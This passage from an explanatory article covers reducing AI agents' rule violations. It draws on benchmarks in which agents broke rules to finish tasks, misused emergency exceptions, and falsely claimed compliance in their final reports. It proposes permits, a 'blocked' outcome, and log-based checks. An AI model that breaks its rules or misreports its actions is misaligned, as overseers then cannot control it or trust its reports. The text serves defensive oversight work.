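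HSE also recommends explaining the reasons for rules and involving workers in writing them, because people are then more likely to accept the rules. None of these experiments compared a rule with and without its reason, so the effect of explanations on agents is unknown. A simple equivalent of consulting workers is to log each time a rule prevents an agent from finishing a task. If one rule stops hundreds of harmless tasks, its owner should probably change it before somebody switches it off.

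### Making it acceptable to stop

A worker who expects blame for an unfinished job has a reason to break a rule that prevents them from finishing it. *Unfinished-Bench* put agents in a similar position by treating every early stop as a failure. Removing this pressure reduced violations of document rules by about a quarter and cut the median number of tool calls from 41 to 22. These tasks could not be completed within the rules, however many calls an agent made.

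*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite approach by telling agents they could quit. It used 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, door locks and medical records. The user's request was harmless but left out something important. In one task, the agent had to transfer the user's entire Bitcoin balance to an address in a note, but the note contained two addresses.

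The researchers compared ordinary instructions with two alternatives. The first told the agent only that it could quit at any time. The second told it that it must quit in certain situations, such as when it could not rule out harm from any available action. A model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

| Change from ordinary instructions | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
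| Agent must quit in specified situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

On average, allowing agents to quit helped much less than explicitly requiring them to, but results varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 and it quit 72% of the tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the stricter instructions and became no safer. GPT-4o became much safer, but its helpfulness score fell from 1.16 to 0.85.

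The result may not carry over to rule violations, because an agent that quits when it doesn't know which Bitcoin address to use has recognised uncertainty, which is absent when a rule is clear. Still, the two studies found effects in the same direction. Agents behaved more safely when their instructions allowed stopping as a proper outcome, and less safely when the instructions required completion.

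A company could combine these findings in one instruction: "If a rule prevents you from finishing, complete the permitted part, name the rule and the person who can lift it, and mark the task as blocked." The harness should accept "blocked" as a valid result and not send the agent back to work. But if a manager's dashboard counts blocked tasks as failures, someone will eventually have a reason to remove the instruction.

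### Giving someone else control of exceptions

Some rules need exceptions. Suppose the backup service breaks down while faulty test records are slowing the live database, and the company decides that `delete_test_orders` should have an emergency option. If the agent can invoke it by typing a reason, the tool has the same weakness as those in *Unfinished-Bench*. The tool can instead require a permit that only the duty manager can issue:

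```
if the backup check fails:
    permit = unexpired permit for this database and month

    if there is no permit to skip the backup:
        refuse "Ask the duty manager for a permit,
                or report this task as blocked."

continue with all the other checks
```

The agent may request a permit but can't create one. The permit waives only the backup check, so the tool still requires the owner's approval and deletes only rows marked as tests. The permit should expire after one use, or the exception could gradually become a routine violation.

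In the judged sample, agents used an emergency or exception option in 35% of the violations. A permit system would have blocked that option, but some agents would probably have found another way to break the rule, so violations might have fallen by less than 35%. Like the hospital's drug alert, a permit system can also cause harmful delays, such as when a real emergency happens while the duty manager is asleep.

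### Supervising actions instead of reports

More supervision is another standard remedy for violations. People may break fewer rules when they expect to be caught, but it isn't safe to assume the same of an agent, which may keep no memory of earlier sessions. Detection is still useful because it lets the company repair the damage, close the gap that allowed the violation or choose another model.

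An agent's final report is a poor way to detect violations. Among the 178 judged violations in *Unfinished-Bench*, agents falsely reported that they had complied in 60 and disclosed the violation in only 67, often with a justification. In most of the rest, they described the action without mentioning that it broke a rule. Models that broke more rules also tended to disclose fewer of their violations, so a supervisor who relied on reports would be less informed about the agents that most needed attention.

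The researchers found the violations by checking the tools' logs and the final state of the systems against the rule, and a company can do the same. After each deletion, the harness can check whether the approval register had a matching entry at the time and whether anyone used an emergency permit. It should alert the owner without going through the agent. For the first few weeks, the owner could also review every task that the agent marks as blocked, because a different model, or the same model under more pressure, might have broken the rule in those tasks.
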